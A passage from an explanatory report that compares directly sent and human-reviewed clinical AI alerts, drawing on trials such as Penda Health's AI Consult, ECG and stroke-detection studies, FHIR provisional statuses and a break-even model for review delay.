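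The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is almost as sick as one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only a score of 65 or more triggers an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is the most likely cause. The study covered 9,938 patients on four general medical units, and the main analysis used the roughly 960 whose scores peaked within seven points of the threshold.

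At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), so the true effect could be very small. The researchers found no significant jump at 65 among patients from before the alerts began or from units without them, as one would expect if the alert caused the difference. But the result was no longer statistically significant when they included patients more than nine points from the threshold. Deaths barely changed (0.4 points lower, with an interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher).

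The Stanford and New Jersey results are hard to combine because Stanford counted a call to the response team as a bad outcome that a good alert should prevent, while in New Jersey more calls were a sign that the system was working. An alert that brought the team to the bedside sooner could therefore look harmful by Stanford's measure, even if it saved the patient.

### Alerts that nobody has to answer

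Sending an alert directly helps only if the recipient acts on it. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean trial, 2,906 admissions triggered an alert, which staff were free to ignore. They reassessed or treated 48.4% of these patients within 24 hours. Those patients had fewer cardiac arrests and deaths than the others, but this is weak evidence of benefit because staff chose whom to treat and may have held back from patients who were already dying.

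Results from smaller Korean hospitals are more encouraging. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) analysed 164,761 admissions to three hospitals that could not afford a rapid response team. The same software showed nurses and doctors a warning beside the vital signs in the record. The hospitals trained their staff but hired nobody and did not require a response to the warnings. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% lower and deaths in hospital 15% lower than before the software was introduced.

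A 15% fall without a reviewer, a response team or a protocol is remarkable and perhaps a little suspicious. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how quickly patients were treated after an alert. The before and after periods hardly overlapped, so other improvements over the years may have contributed, and a national healthcare crisis disrupted the later period. Four authors work for the company that makes the software. The paper also cites a randomized trial of another AI score that hospitals displayed in much the same passive way, with no required response. That score did not improve patients' outcomes, but it was less accurate, and the COVID-19 pandemic complicated the trial.

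A randomized trial summarized by NEJM Journal Watch tested software that looks for signs of concern in nurses' documentation, across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In the units assigned to the software, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This is stronger evidence that an early warning system can save lives than the evidence from New Jersey or Kaiser. However, the trial did not test the effect of an extra screen, because the comparison units did not have the system at all. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, also concludes that evidence of better outcomes from such scores remains limited and inconsistent.

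Some hospitals let the bedside nurse filter alerts, which adds much less delay than a remote queue. In the emergency departments described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received the sepsis alert and decided whether to tell the doctor. They passed on about 55% of alerts. The researchers chose nurses partly because nurses open charts often, while a doctor responsible for 15 to 20 patients might not open the right one in time. Supporters of direct alerts can accept this arrangement because a nurse who is already looking after the patient can act. However, a busy nurse may wrongly discard an alert, as a remote reviewer may.

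### Heart recordings without a technician

Patients with fainting or palpitations often wear a heart monitor for days or weeks. A technician then reviews the recording with the help of simpler software and selects episodes to report to the doctor. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model, DeepRhythmAI, could select the episodes instead. The doctor would still review the episodes it selected, but no human would see the rest of the recording.

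The researchers ran the model on recordings made from 14,606 US patients between 2016 and 2019. A total of 167 technicians had already analysed these recordings as part of normal care. The researchers drew a random sample of 5,235 short strips that the model, the technicians or both had labelled. Panels of three, mostly cardiologists, then labelled every heartbeat without knowing why each strip had been chosen. The main results concern critical arrhythmias, such as a pause of at least 3.5 seconds or a dangerously fast rhythm lasting at least 10 seconds.

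| Critical arrhythmias | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False positives per 1,000 patient-days | 12 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 71.3% | 82.7% |

A clinic with 1,000 patients wearing monitors would get about seven extra false alarms a day, which a few doctors could probably manage, but it would miss about 41 fewer diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The technicians did relatively worse on longer recordings, and the researchers suggest that fatigue, time pressure and limited memory may be among the reasons.

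The trade-off is less favorable for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers that can lead to cardiac arrest. It is one of the findings for which a doctor would most want an immediate alert. The model found 98.0% of cases and the technicians 64.4%, but only 27% of the model's detections were correct, compared with 68% of the technicians', so nearly three in four alerts sent straight from the model would be false.

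These results support the worry that a human step can lose true findings, but they don't measure how many would be lost if people reviewed the AI's alerts before they were sent. The technicians were searching whole recordings with older software. If they had checked only the episodes that DeepRhythmAI flagged, which nobody tested, they might have removed many of the false positives and lost few true findings.

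Because the comparison was retrospective, no doctor received a DeepRhythmAI alert while a patient was wearing the monitor. The study therefore can't show whether patients would have been treated sooner or lived longer. It also can't count arrhythmias that both the model and the technicians missed, so the true sensitivity of both may be lower. Medicalgorithmics, the company behind the model, also made the monitors and employs some of the authors, although the study's steering group met without company staff.

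### Stroke scans

Stroke software lets hospitals alert specialists quickly without giving up expert reading of the scan. When a patient arrives with a suspected stroke, the hospital takes a CT scan of the arteries, and the scanner automatically sends the images to the software. If the software finds a likely blockage in a large artery, it sends an alert to the stroke team's phones. The specialists can look at the images on their phones and start preparing for thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot, while the radiologist reads the scan as usual. A false alert interrupts the specialists only briefly, since they look at the images before treating anyone.

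The best early test took place at four Houston hospitals in 2021 and early 2022. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals start without the alerts and switch them on one at a time. The order was random, except that the main academic hospital went last. Sending and analysing a scan took less than five minutes on average.

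Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the alerts shortened the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes. The result was almost unchanged after adjusting for gradual improvement over the study period. Some of the gain may have come from the app's group messaging, which the hospitals switched on at the same time as the alerts.

There was no difference in how many patients regained their independence, how long they stayed in hospital or how soon they received clot-dissolving drugs. Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients to 13 of 103, but that drop is too large for 11 minutes to explain, especially when independence did not improve. Chance or differences between the patients seem more likely explanations. The trial also included only people who went on to have a thrombectomy, so it could not show how often the software woke a specialist for no reason.

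More recent publications mostly add to the evidence on speed. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, compared 84 patients treated before one US hospital adopted the same company's software with 138 treated afterwards, and found that the procedure started sooner. Their data end in July 2022, and one author works for the company. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a scoping review, includes a similar study of 262 patients in which the procedure started 15 minutes sooner at the main hospital and transfers from outlying hospitals were 37 minutes faster. The larger gain for transfers is plausible because, without the software, an outlying hospital has to identify the blockage and then find a specialist elsewhere. But stroke centres are always trying to get faster, so some of the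 improvement in simple before-and-after comparisons may have happened without the software.

### New Jersey and Kaiser compared

The raw results from Kaiser's screened alerts and New Jersey's direct alerts are almost identical.

| | Kaiser (screened) | New Jersey (direct) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Hospitals not yet running the programme, plus an earlier year | High-risk patients before the system started |
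| Deaths counted | Within 30 days of the alert | In hospital |
| Mortality without the programme | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Mortality with the programme | 15.8% | 18.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| After adjustment | Risk 16% lower | Odds 18% lower |

New Jersey's 18% is a reduction in odds, so it can't be compared directly with Kaiser's 16% reduction in risk. Converted to risk, New Jersey's reduction is about 14%. That is within Kaiser's confidence interval of 10% to 22%, so neither programme has a meaningful lead.

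Screening may still make a difference, because neither study varied the route of the alert while keeping everything else the same. Each compared a whole programme with ordinary care, and the two programmes used different software and thresholds and treated different patients. Kaiser's dedicated response nurses might have saved enough lives to hide any harm from the remote review. New Jersey's training and sepsis alert could equally have hidden harm from false alerts.

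The two systems also had different amounts of time to spare. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that Kaiser's 12-hour warnings don't require an immediate response, so a half-hour review by a remote nurse takes up little of the available time. New Jersey's score often gives an hour's warning or less, so even clearly better results at Kaiser would not show that New Jersey should have a nurse review alerts first.

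A trial could settle the question by using the same score, threshold and response team in every hospital and varying only whether a nurse screens the alerts first. The Houston researchers rejected randomizing individual patients because staff might not know whether to expect an alert. It would be better to randomly assign whole hospitals to screened or direct alerts, then switch each to the other method after several months so that it serves as its own comparison.

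Remote nurses would review every alert in both periods. During the direct periods, the alert would go out at once and the researchers would keep the nurse's verdict from the response team. They could then count the true alerts the nurse would have stopped and the wasted visits the nurse would have prevented. They would need to follow everyone who crossed the threshold, including patients whose alerts a nurse discarded, and check whether responders became slower as false alerts accumulated. A third group, whose alerts the software generated but did not send, would show whether either route was better than sending no alert. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients with a comparison group of this kind, but hospitals that already trust their alerts may refuse to withhold them.

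*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a stepped-wedge randomized trial of ward alerts in several Korean hospitals. The trial is designed to test whether the alerts work, but a similar network of hospitals could compare sending alerts directly to those who can act with having someone review them first.

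The main obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it would need. If 20% of alerted patients die with screened alerts and 19% with direct ones, a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for variation between hospitals. At Kaiser's rate of 16,000 alerts a year, that would take at least three years. A trial that measured only the time until someone examined the patient could be much smaller, but it would mostly confirm that removing the review step saves time.

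## The case for sending a provisional alert now and reviewing it afterwards

A hospital that sends only one message per alert has to choose between sending it immediately and reviewing it first. With a provisional alert, it can send the unreviewed message at once and follow it with a second that confirms, corrects or withdraws the first. This avoids delaying the alert for review and still leaves a reliable record.

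For the invented surgical patient, the software produced its finding at 03:15 and treatment began at 04:15. Suppose the hospital had paged the response team when it sent her chart to the remote nurse, and every other step had taken as long as before. A team nurse would have read the page at 03:29 and started treatment by 03:47. The remote nurse would still have finished the review at 03:43, probably while the team nurse was at the bedside. This would have removed the full 28-minute delay from the review, and the record would still show who reviewed the alert and when.

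### Provisional results in older practice

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, requires a pharmacist to review a drug order before a nurse gives the drug, unless waiting would harm the patient or a doctor personally controls how the drug is ordered, prepared and given. A nurse can therefore take adrenaline from a ward cabinet during a cardiac arrest without waiting for a pharmacist, and many hospitals have a pharmacist review such withdrawals afterwards. The emergency exception depends on the situation, so the same drug gets the usual check when waiting would not harm the patient.

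Radiology departments often work in two stages at night. A trainee or remote radiologist reads an emergency scan and issues a preliminary report, which the emergency doctors act on. A senior radiologist later reads the same images and issues the final report. If the reports differ in a way that could change treatment, the radiologist should contact the treating doctor under professional guidance, because a correction left in the record may go unnoticed. In comparisons of the two readings, important differences have generally appeared in a few per cent of scans at most.

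Laboratories release many routine results without human review. Software releases a result if it falls within set limits, fits the patient's earlier results and comes from a machine that has passed its quality checks, and holds the rest for a technologist. US federal rules require the laboratory to alert the clinician immediately when a result suggests a threat to life. A laboratory that discovers it has reported a wrong result must tell the people using that result, issue a corrected report and keep both versions. The *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* from HL7, which writes the main standards for exchanging health data, notes that diagnostic services routinely issue provisional reports and sometimes withdraw released ones.

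Laboratory practice only partly supports the case for provisional alerts. Software holds back unusual results, which include many of the dangerous ones. Many laboratories have a technologist look at a critical value before reporting it by telephone, and some rerun the test first. This is practical because the technologist is already at the bench and the check is short.

The bigger difference is how often the first version is right. If 2% of overnight readings need changing, a doctor can rely on nearly all of them, and corrections are rare enough to get attention. In Edelson and colleagues' data, eCART produced 129 alerts per 1,000 patients, and 94 of them were false. A hospital that sent all 129 immediately and withdrew the false ones in separate messages would send 223 messages, not counting confirmations, and most alerts would end in a withdrawal. The older practices show that hospitals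 can run a two-stage system, but not that staff will keep responding when most first messages turn out to be wrong.

### How the record shows that a finding is provisional

Computers can handle provisional findings properly only if every system marks them the same way. HL7's main current standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), organizes health data into units called resources. A measurement or score is recorded in a resource called an Observation. Every Observation has a status, and the statuses that matter for an alert are listed below.

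| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Preliminary | An early result that may be incomplete or unverified |
| Final | The result is complete |
| Amended | Changed after it was final, with new information or a correction |
| Corrected | Changed after it was final, to fix an error |
| Cancelled | Nobody started or completed the measurement |
| Entered in error | Withdrawn after release, because the record should never have existed |

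According to HL7, a result that someone must sign or release stays preliminary until they do. An unreviewed alert fits that description well.

A false alert is harder to classify. The software may have calculated the score correctly from correct data, even though the patient turns out to be fine. "Entered in error" seems wrong in that case, because the software did produce that score. HL7 also advises using "cancelled" instead if anyone has already acted on the record, but "cancelled" describes a measurement that nobody completed. It is probably best to mark the score as final and record the reviewer's conclusion separately. If a hospital doesn't agree on a method in advance, staff will choose different codes for the same event, and the hospital won't be able to count its false alerts.

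The status doesn't show who or what produced a result. FHIR records this in a separate resource called Provenance, which points to the result and lists when it was created or changed, which people and systems took part, and what information they used. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to recording the use of AI in health data, adapts Provenance for AI. The guide includes fields for the software's name and version, a description of the model and its training data, the instructions given to the model, the patient data it received, and the person who verified the output. HL7 has also added a way to record how certain the software was.

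Under the guide, any resource that AI has influenced must carry an AI label, but a Provenance record is optional. The version that HL7 put out for comment in January 2026 also included a code for AI content that a clinician had reviewed and asserted, but HL7 has since removed that code. An alert that a nurse has approved now carries the same label as one that nobody has seen. Other systems can tell them apart only by the status and the Provenance record, if there is one. A hospital that wants to send provisional alerts should therefore require Provenance records for them, which the guide allows.

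The guide is still a trial standard, and its November 2026 build was not yet an authorised publication. HL7 relies on the system that produces the data to label AI involvement correctly. The guide sets out how to store this information, but no patient study has tested whether storing it makes care safer.

### One alert from release to correction

Suppose on the same night the software also flags a 74-year-old man in the next bay. The ward nurse counted 14 breaths a minute but typed 34. The hospital sends a provisional alert, and the record changes as follows.

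| | Released at 03:15 | Reviewed at 03:43 | Corrected at 03:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Status | Preliminary | Final | Corrected |
| Risk score | 68 | 68 | 31 |
| AI label | Present | Present | Present |
| Breathing rate used | 34 | 34 | 14 |
| Author in Provenance | Software, with its version number | Software | Software |
| Verifier in Provenance | None | Remote nurse | Team nurse |
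| Message to the team | Unreviewed alert | Confirmation | Withdrawal |

The remote nurse approved a false alert because the chart contained the same wrong number that the software used. The team nurse found the mistake by counting the man's breaths. If the hospital keeps a Provenance record for each version, an investigator can later see that the software used a breathing rate of 34, that the remote nurse approved the score without having entered the rate, and that the team nurse corrected it seven minutes later.

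In HL7, the status "corrected" applies only to changes to a final result, so it doesn't flag a provisional score that changes on review. If the remote nurse had spotted the typing error at 03:43, the score would have gone from a preliminary 68 to a final 31 without ever being marked "corrected". A doctor who had seen only the 68 would have to compare versions to discover the change. For a provisional alert, the hospital therefore needs to send a notice whenever the score or conclusion changes, whatever the status.

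The example also raises the question of who should review the alert. In radiology the second reader is usually more expert than the first, but a responder who has examined the patient may know more than the remote nurse by the time the review is finished. It would often make sense to count the responder's assessment as the review. The remote nurse could then concentrate on unanswered alerts and on teams that have not reached the bedside and could still turn back.

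### Routing by urgency and by the origin of the data

A hospital doesn't have to treat every alert the same way. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes software that filters alarms from patients monitored at home. It cites research that found 74% to 99% of alarms from patient monitors needed no action.

Veritas-RPM first tags each piece of data by its origin: a device, the patient, the health record or a language model's inference. It compares the readings with thresholds and sends each possible alert to one or more of six specialist modules. One looks for loose sensors, for example, and another for low oxygen levels that are normal for a patient with COPD, a chronic lung disease. A final module combines their conclusions and either suppresses the alert or passes it to staff. If it can't resolve a conflict between them, it passes the alert on.

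The design does not let information inferred by a language model help suppress an alert unless a person has confirmed it. This is sensible, but data from other sources can be wrong too. The software normally investigates a blood oxygen level below 94%, but it accepts levels down to 86% if the patient's record shows COPD. If someone copied that diagnosis into the wrong chart, the software could silence a real alarm, and the source tag would show only that the diagnosis came from the record.

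Misro and colleagues have tested Veritas-RPM only on synthetic data. It suppressed 82 of 98 false alarms (83.7%). It did worse when its modules disagreed, and it suppressed none of the three alarms in which a sensor problem coincided with a medical condition. More importantly, all 98 cases were false alarms, so software that suppressed everything would have scored 100%. Nobody knows yet how many real emergencies Veritas-RPM would suppress. The next planned test uses 200 real cases, but its main target is again reducing false alarms. The published code also leaves out the clinical rules, so other researchers can't easily check them.

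The origin tags may be more useful for deciding which alerts to hold for review than which to suppress. A hospital could immediately send an alert based on a clear device reading and hold one based on a language model's interpretation of an old note. A tagging error would then delay an alert, but staff would still see it.

Some signs are so dangerous that they should trigger an alert without waiting for review, whatever the model finds. *AeroSpectra Sentinel* (Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a prototype that checks recordings of breathing for asthma. In a very severe attack, so little air moves that the wheeze can disappear, so a person with a quiet chest may be healthy or close to death. The prototype therefore escalates if the patient can't speak, is confused or has very low oxygen, however reassuring the sound is. It needs a rule like this because its best sound model missed 6 of 30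 asthma recordings in a test on stored data. The author tested the language-model part of the system on 40 simulated cases, and no patients have used the system for care.

### What should happen when the reviewer is late

A hospital that reviews alerts before sending them can still limit the delay by setting a deadline for the review. If the deadline passes without a review, the software can keep holding the alert, send it to a second reviewer, or release it marked as unreviewed. The arguments for each option are based on how the options are likely to fail rather than on patient trials.

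In the earlier example, six alerts arrive together and one reviewer needs eight minutes per chart. If the software holds every alert until someone has reviewed it, the average wait is 28 minutes and the last alert waits 48. If it instead releases any unreviewed alert after ten minutes, the reviewer finishes one chart and the other five alerts go out unreviewed. If the software is as accurate as eCART, one or two of those five are probably real. The team makes three or four wasted trips, but no alert is held for more than ten minutes.

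| | Hold by default | Release by default |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has too many alerts | Real alerts wait where the team can't see them | False alerts reach the team on a busy night |
| The review system breaks down | Alerts stop, and the ward seems quiet | Alerts continue without review |
| Staff get used to the rule | The team takes silence as a sign of safety | Reviewers let the deadline do their work |

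Failures are easier to notice under automatic release. A team that receives five unreviewed alerts in ten minutes will complain, and someone will find out why, whereas a team that receives none may not suspect a problem until a patient collapses. But the timer has to run on separate equipment from the review system, or the same fault could stop both.

Release by default suits the alert but not the diagnosis, which should still stay out of the permanent record until someone has checked it.

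With automatic release, an alert can be delayed and still go out unreviewed. In the example, this happened to five of the six alerts, which each waited ten minutes. If this happens often, the hospital would do better to send provisional alerts immediately. A deadline makes most sense where reviewers nearly always meet it and automatic release is needed only on the occasional bad night. The hospital should count how many alerts are released automatically, because a rising number shows that the review is failing.

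Passing the alert to a second reviewer avoids some of these problems, as in the wearable-sensor pilot that called the senior nurse after 30 minutes. But it adds another wait, and at 3 a.m. the second reviewer may be busy with the same surge as the first. If the second reviewer also missed the deadline, an urgent alert would still have to be released without review.

### When the readings are missing

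None of these rules helps a patient who has no recent data. Software that scores only the readings it receives may not flag a patient whom staff have not measured since the previous evening, and a missed measurement may be a sign that the ward is overstretched.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts reports for people with chronic diseases and labels each case as urgent, needing attention or stable. If a patient has missed a critical monitoring task, such as daily blood pressure checks for someone with hypertension, the software labels the case urgent even if the other data look good. In a pilot, three doctors reviewed 24 reports and rated the urgency labels about as highly as their own usual practice. The pilot measured doctors' opinions of the reports and did not test whether escalation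 helped patients.

The rule could easily produce too many urgent cases. If patients forget their blood pressure check on one day in ten, and any missed check makes a case urgent, about half of them would become urgent within a week. A hospital ward would need a narrower rule, such as escalating only when observations are an hour overdue and the previous score was high. The first step could be a message asking the ward nurse to take the observations, which takes far less staff time than sending the response team.

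### Making the review faster

A shorter review reduces the need for provisional alerts. In the six-alert example, reducing the time per chart from eight minutes to two would cut the longest wait from 48 minutes to 12. Reviewers spend much of their time finding the relevant facts, so one way to shorten the review is to show the evidence beside the claim. A reviewer who sees that the breathing rate rose from 18 to 32 in four hours, with a link to each reading, doesn't have to search the chart.

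*EndoExtract* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) applied this to ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The software extracts more than 150 items from each report but requires a person to check only five that call for judgement, such as the type of disease. For each answer, it highlights the supporting sentence in the original report. The team chose which items a person must check after watching two research assistants, who trusted the extracted numbers but doubted the interpretations.

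People may trust a field that the software often gets wrong. It would be safer to measure each field's error rate before deciding which ones to leave unreviewed, and then keep checking a random sample. Four specialists in a workshop liked the highlighting, but numbers were still hard to verify, and the specialists worried that it would encourage people to skim. The team did not measure accuracy or time saved. The reports were for research and audit, so even a good result would not transfer directly to urgent alerts.

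Evidence links are useful only if they lead to evidence that supports the claim. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, asked general-purpose language models to cite medical papers for their advice on rare nerve and muscle diseases. For the best model, only 15.3% of the citations were relevant, and most of the rest were real papers about something else. A reviewer who only checked that the links worked would have accepted those papers. The team's own system draws its claims from a structured database of papers, and three neurologists found its answers easier to verify. Yet when a language model audited 200 claims, it found that the cited summary directly supported only 53% of them, contradicted 1%, and was on topic but did not establish the claim for the rest. The study used test scenarios and involved no patients under treatment.

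Better presentation may not save time. Zhang and colleagues put explanatory charts beside the text, and the doctors changed only about 8% of the content. But the doctors reported no significant time saving compared with writing the reports themselves, which usually took at least 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to responsibility, since doctors have to read every sentence they will answer for. If they are right, review becomes much faster only when the hospital formally decides which parts the reviewer need not check and accepts responsibility for errors in them.

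### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested immediate, unreviewed advice on a large number of patients. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that reads the record during a visit and comments on it. The study version used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nobody screens the comments before they appear, but the system stores them so that Penda's quality team can review them later.

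The software runs whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can reject the advice. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Penda adjusted the thresholds repeatedly because early versions interrupted clinicians too often over gaps in the patient's history.

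Timing mattered even in ordinary clinic visits. Penda first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. During the rollout, responses slowed as more clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers reworked the code until the average response time was under three seconds. Penda judged speed more important than the better answers a slower model might give. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing kept waiting in case a warning was coming.

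In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors, though the random assignment and blinded ratings make the result more convincing.

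The colours tracked the rate of treatment errors, but many green visits still had them. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red treatment warning, 54% of those that ended on yellow and 34% of those that ended on green. Error rates for the choice of tests did not clearly differ by colour. A hospital that did not review green items would miss many errors.

Better records did not clearly improve patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within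 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial therefore doesn't establish a benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Few patients did badly in either group, which made any improvement hard to detect. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in mostly the same clinics. Clinicians in that study had learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them, so any of them in the comparison group may have narrowed the difference. Reviewers found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

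Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Since clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, they must have ignored some or all of it in at least 521 of those 716. The high safety rating is encouraging for sending advice without review, but much good advice was apparently wasted.

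*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of a language-model tool in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, which may be Penda's. The tool gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most often about medicines, and clinicians adopted them at least partly in 59% of those cases. Clinicians therefore followed harmful advice to some extent in about one visit in 22. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, but clinicians clearly could not be relied on to reject bad advice.

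AI Consult is similar to a provisional alert, but the clinician is already with the patient, so a false alert wastes a few seconds and nobody has to travel. There is also no second message to confirm or withdraw the first. The Kenyan results show that software can safely give prompt, unreviewed advice in that setting, but not how a response team would react to alerts that the hospital keeps withdrawing.

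### Corrections that miss their readers

The most serious objection to provisional alerts is that a correction may not reach everyone who saw the original. Changing the status in the record doesn't notify a nurse who has already read the page and put the device away. Someone may also have mentioned the alert at handover or typed "possible sepsis" into a note, and the status change won't correct what they said or wrote.

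FHIR leaves much of this problem to the receiving software. HL7's *2015May core #250*, a request to clarify the standard, quotes the standard's instruction that applications must "take careful note of updated reports" and handle retracted ones appropriately. A product could display the first version correctly and never check for a second. Staff could also see a withdrawal too late. In the London surgical unit, nurses took a median of 111 minutes to acknowledge an alert, and after a delay that long the patient might already have received an unnecessary drug.

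Hospitals can reduce the risk by treating a withdrawal as an urgent message. The system would record everyone who opened the original alert and send the withdrawal to all of them, and a person would phone any clinician who had already started treatment. This is roughly what laboratories and radiologists do when they discover an important error. To avoid doubling the number of pages, the system could silently update an alert that nobody has opened yet. It should also keep preliminary findings out of discharge summaries and out of the data that other AI tools read.

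Hospitals that review alerts before sending them still need a way to correct them. The alert for the man in the next bay passed its review and was still wrong, and waiting for that review would not have helped a hospital that had no way to recall the alert. Corrections would be much more common with provisional alerts, though, so a hospital that handles corrections badly should fix that before it starts sending provisional alerts.

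### Labels that people ignore

Some staff may also ignore the word "unreviewed" and treat a provisional alert as a confirmed diagnosis, particularly if the software has been right recently. Others will learn to wait for the confirmation, so the hospital will have the delay of reviewing alerts before they are sent, as well as the extra messages.

Penda's experience suggests that the second reaction is a real danger even when an alert fills the screen. In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the red alerts left red warnings unresolved in roughly 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. But the least responsive clinicians were getting worse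 again by the end of the study.

Training helps, but limiting what a provisional alert allows people to do is more dependable. The alert could allow a nurse to go to the bedside, repeat the vital signs and take blood for tests, none of which does much harm if the alert is false. A clinician would have to examine the patient before anyone started antibiotics or moved the patient to intensive care. A nurse who overlooked the provisional label on a false alert would then make an unnecessary visit, but the doctor would still base treatment on the examination.

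## How to calculate whether an alert can wait for review

If staff are allowed to do little more than check on the patient before an alert is reviewed, a false alert does less harm, so review prevents less. A hospital can use seven quantities to estimate whether the remaining benefit of review justifies the delay. The values below are illustrative, and one unit of harm is one wasted trip by the response team.

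| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of alerts that are true | 0.3 |
| q | Share of false alerts the reviewer stops | 0.8 |
| s | Share of true alerts the reviewer wrongly dismisses | 0.05 |
| F | Harm of a false alert | 1 |
| M | Harm of a missed event | 20 |
| D(t) | Harm of delaying a true alert by t minutes | 0.1 per minute |
| r | Cost of one review | 0 |

Setting M at 20 means that missing an event is as bad as 20 wasted trips, the same ratio that Cerebral's staff chose for missed crises and false alarms.

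### The break-even delay

Suppose the software raises 100 alerts, of which 70 are false and 30 are true. The reviewer stops 56 of the false alerts, which prevents 56 units of harm, but also wrongly dismisses 1.5 true alerts on average, which causes 30 units. The other 28.5 true alerts go out late, and each minute of delay adds 2.85 units of harm in total. Review with no delay would therefore prevent a net 26 units of harm, and a delay of about nine minutes cancels that benefit.

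For a single average alert, review prevents harm of (1 − p)qF. Against this, a true alert arrives late with probability 1 − s and never arrives with probability s, and each review costs r. Reviewing first is better when

(1 − p)qF > p[(1 − s)D(t) + sM] + r

The 28-minute review of the invented surgical patient would fail this test because, over 100 alerts, it would lose about 110 units and save 56.

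If a missed event is as bad as 50 wasted trips, review does more harm than good even with no delay. The 1.5 dismissed alerts then do as much harm as 75 wasted trips, more than the equivalent of 56 that the reviewer prevents, so hiring faster reviewers would not help. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change to the example | Longest review that is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 9 minutes |
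| Delay costs 0.01 per minute | 91 minutes |
| A false alert costs 2 | 29 minutes |
| Only 10% of alerts are true | 65 minutes |
| Reviewer dismisses 1% of true alerts | 17 minutes |
| Reviewer dismisses 10% of true alerts | None |
| A missed event costs 50 | None |

Review is most useful when the software is often wrong and the patient's condition changes slowly, which is roughly Kaiser's situation. The result is also very sensitive to s. If a missed event is as bad as 200 wasted trips, a reviewer who dismisses one true alert in 100 does more harm than good, however fast the review. A hospital therefore needs to measure q and s for its own reviewers rather than rely on a guess such as "about 5%".

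### When alerts queue for one reviewer

The delay t depends on how many other alerts are waiting. Suppose alerts arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order. Reviews take five minutes on average, with many short ones and a few long ones, so the reviewer finishes about 12 an hour when busy. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) work through this standard case in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. The average time from an alert's arrival to its release, in hours, is 1 / (12 minus the number of alerts arriving per hour).

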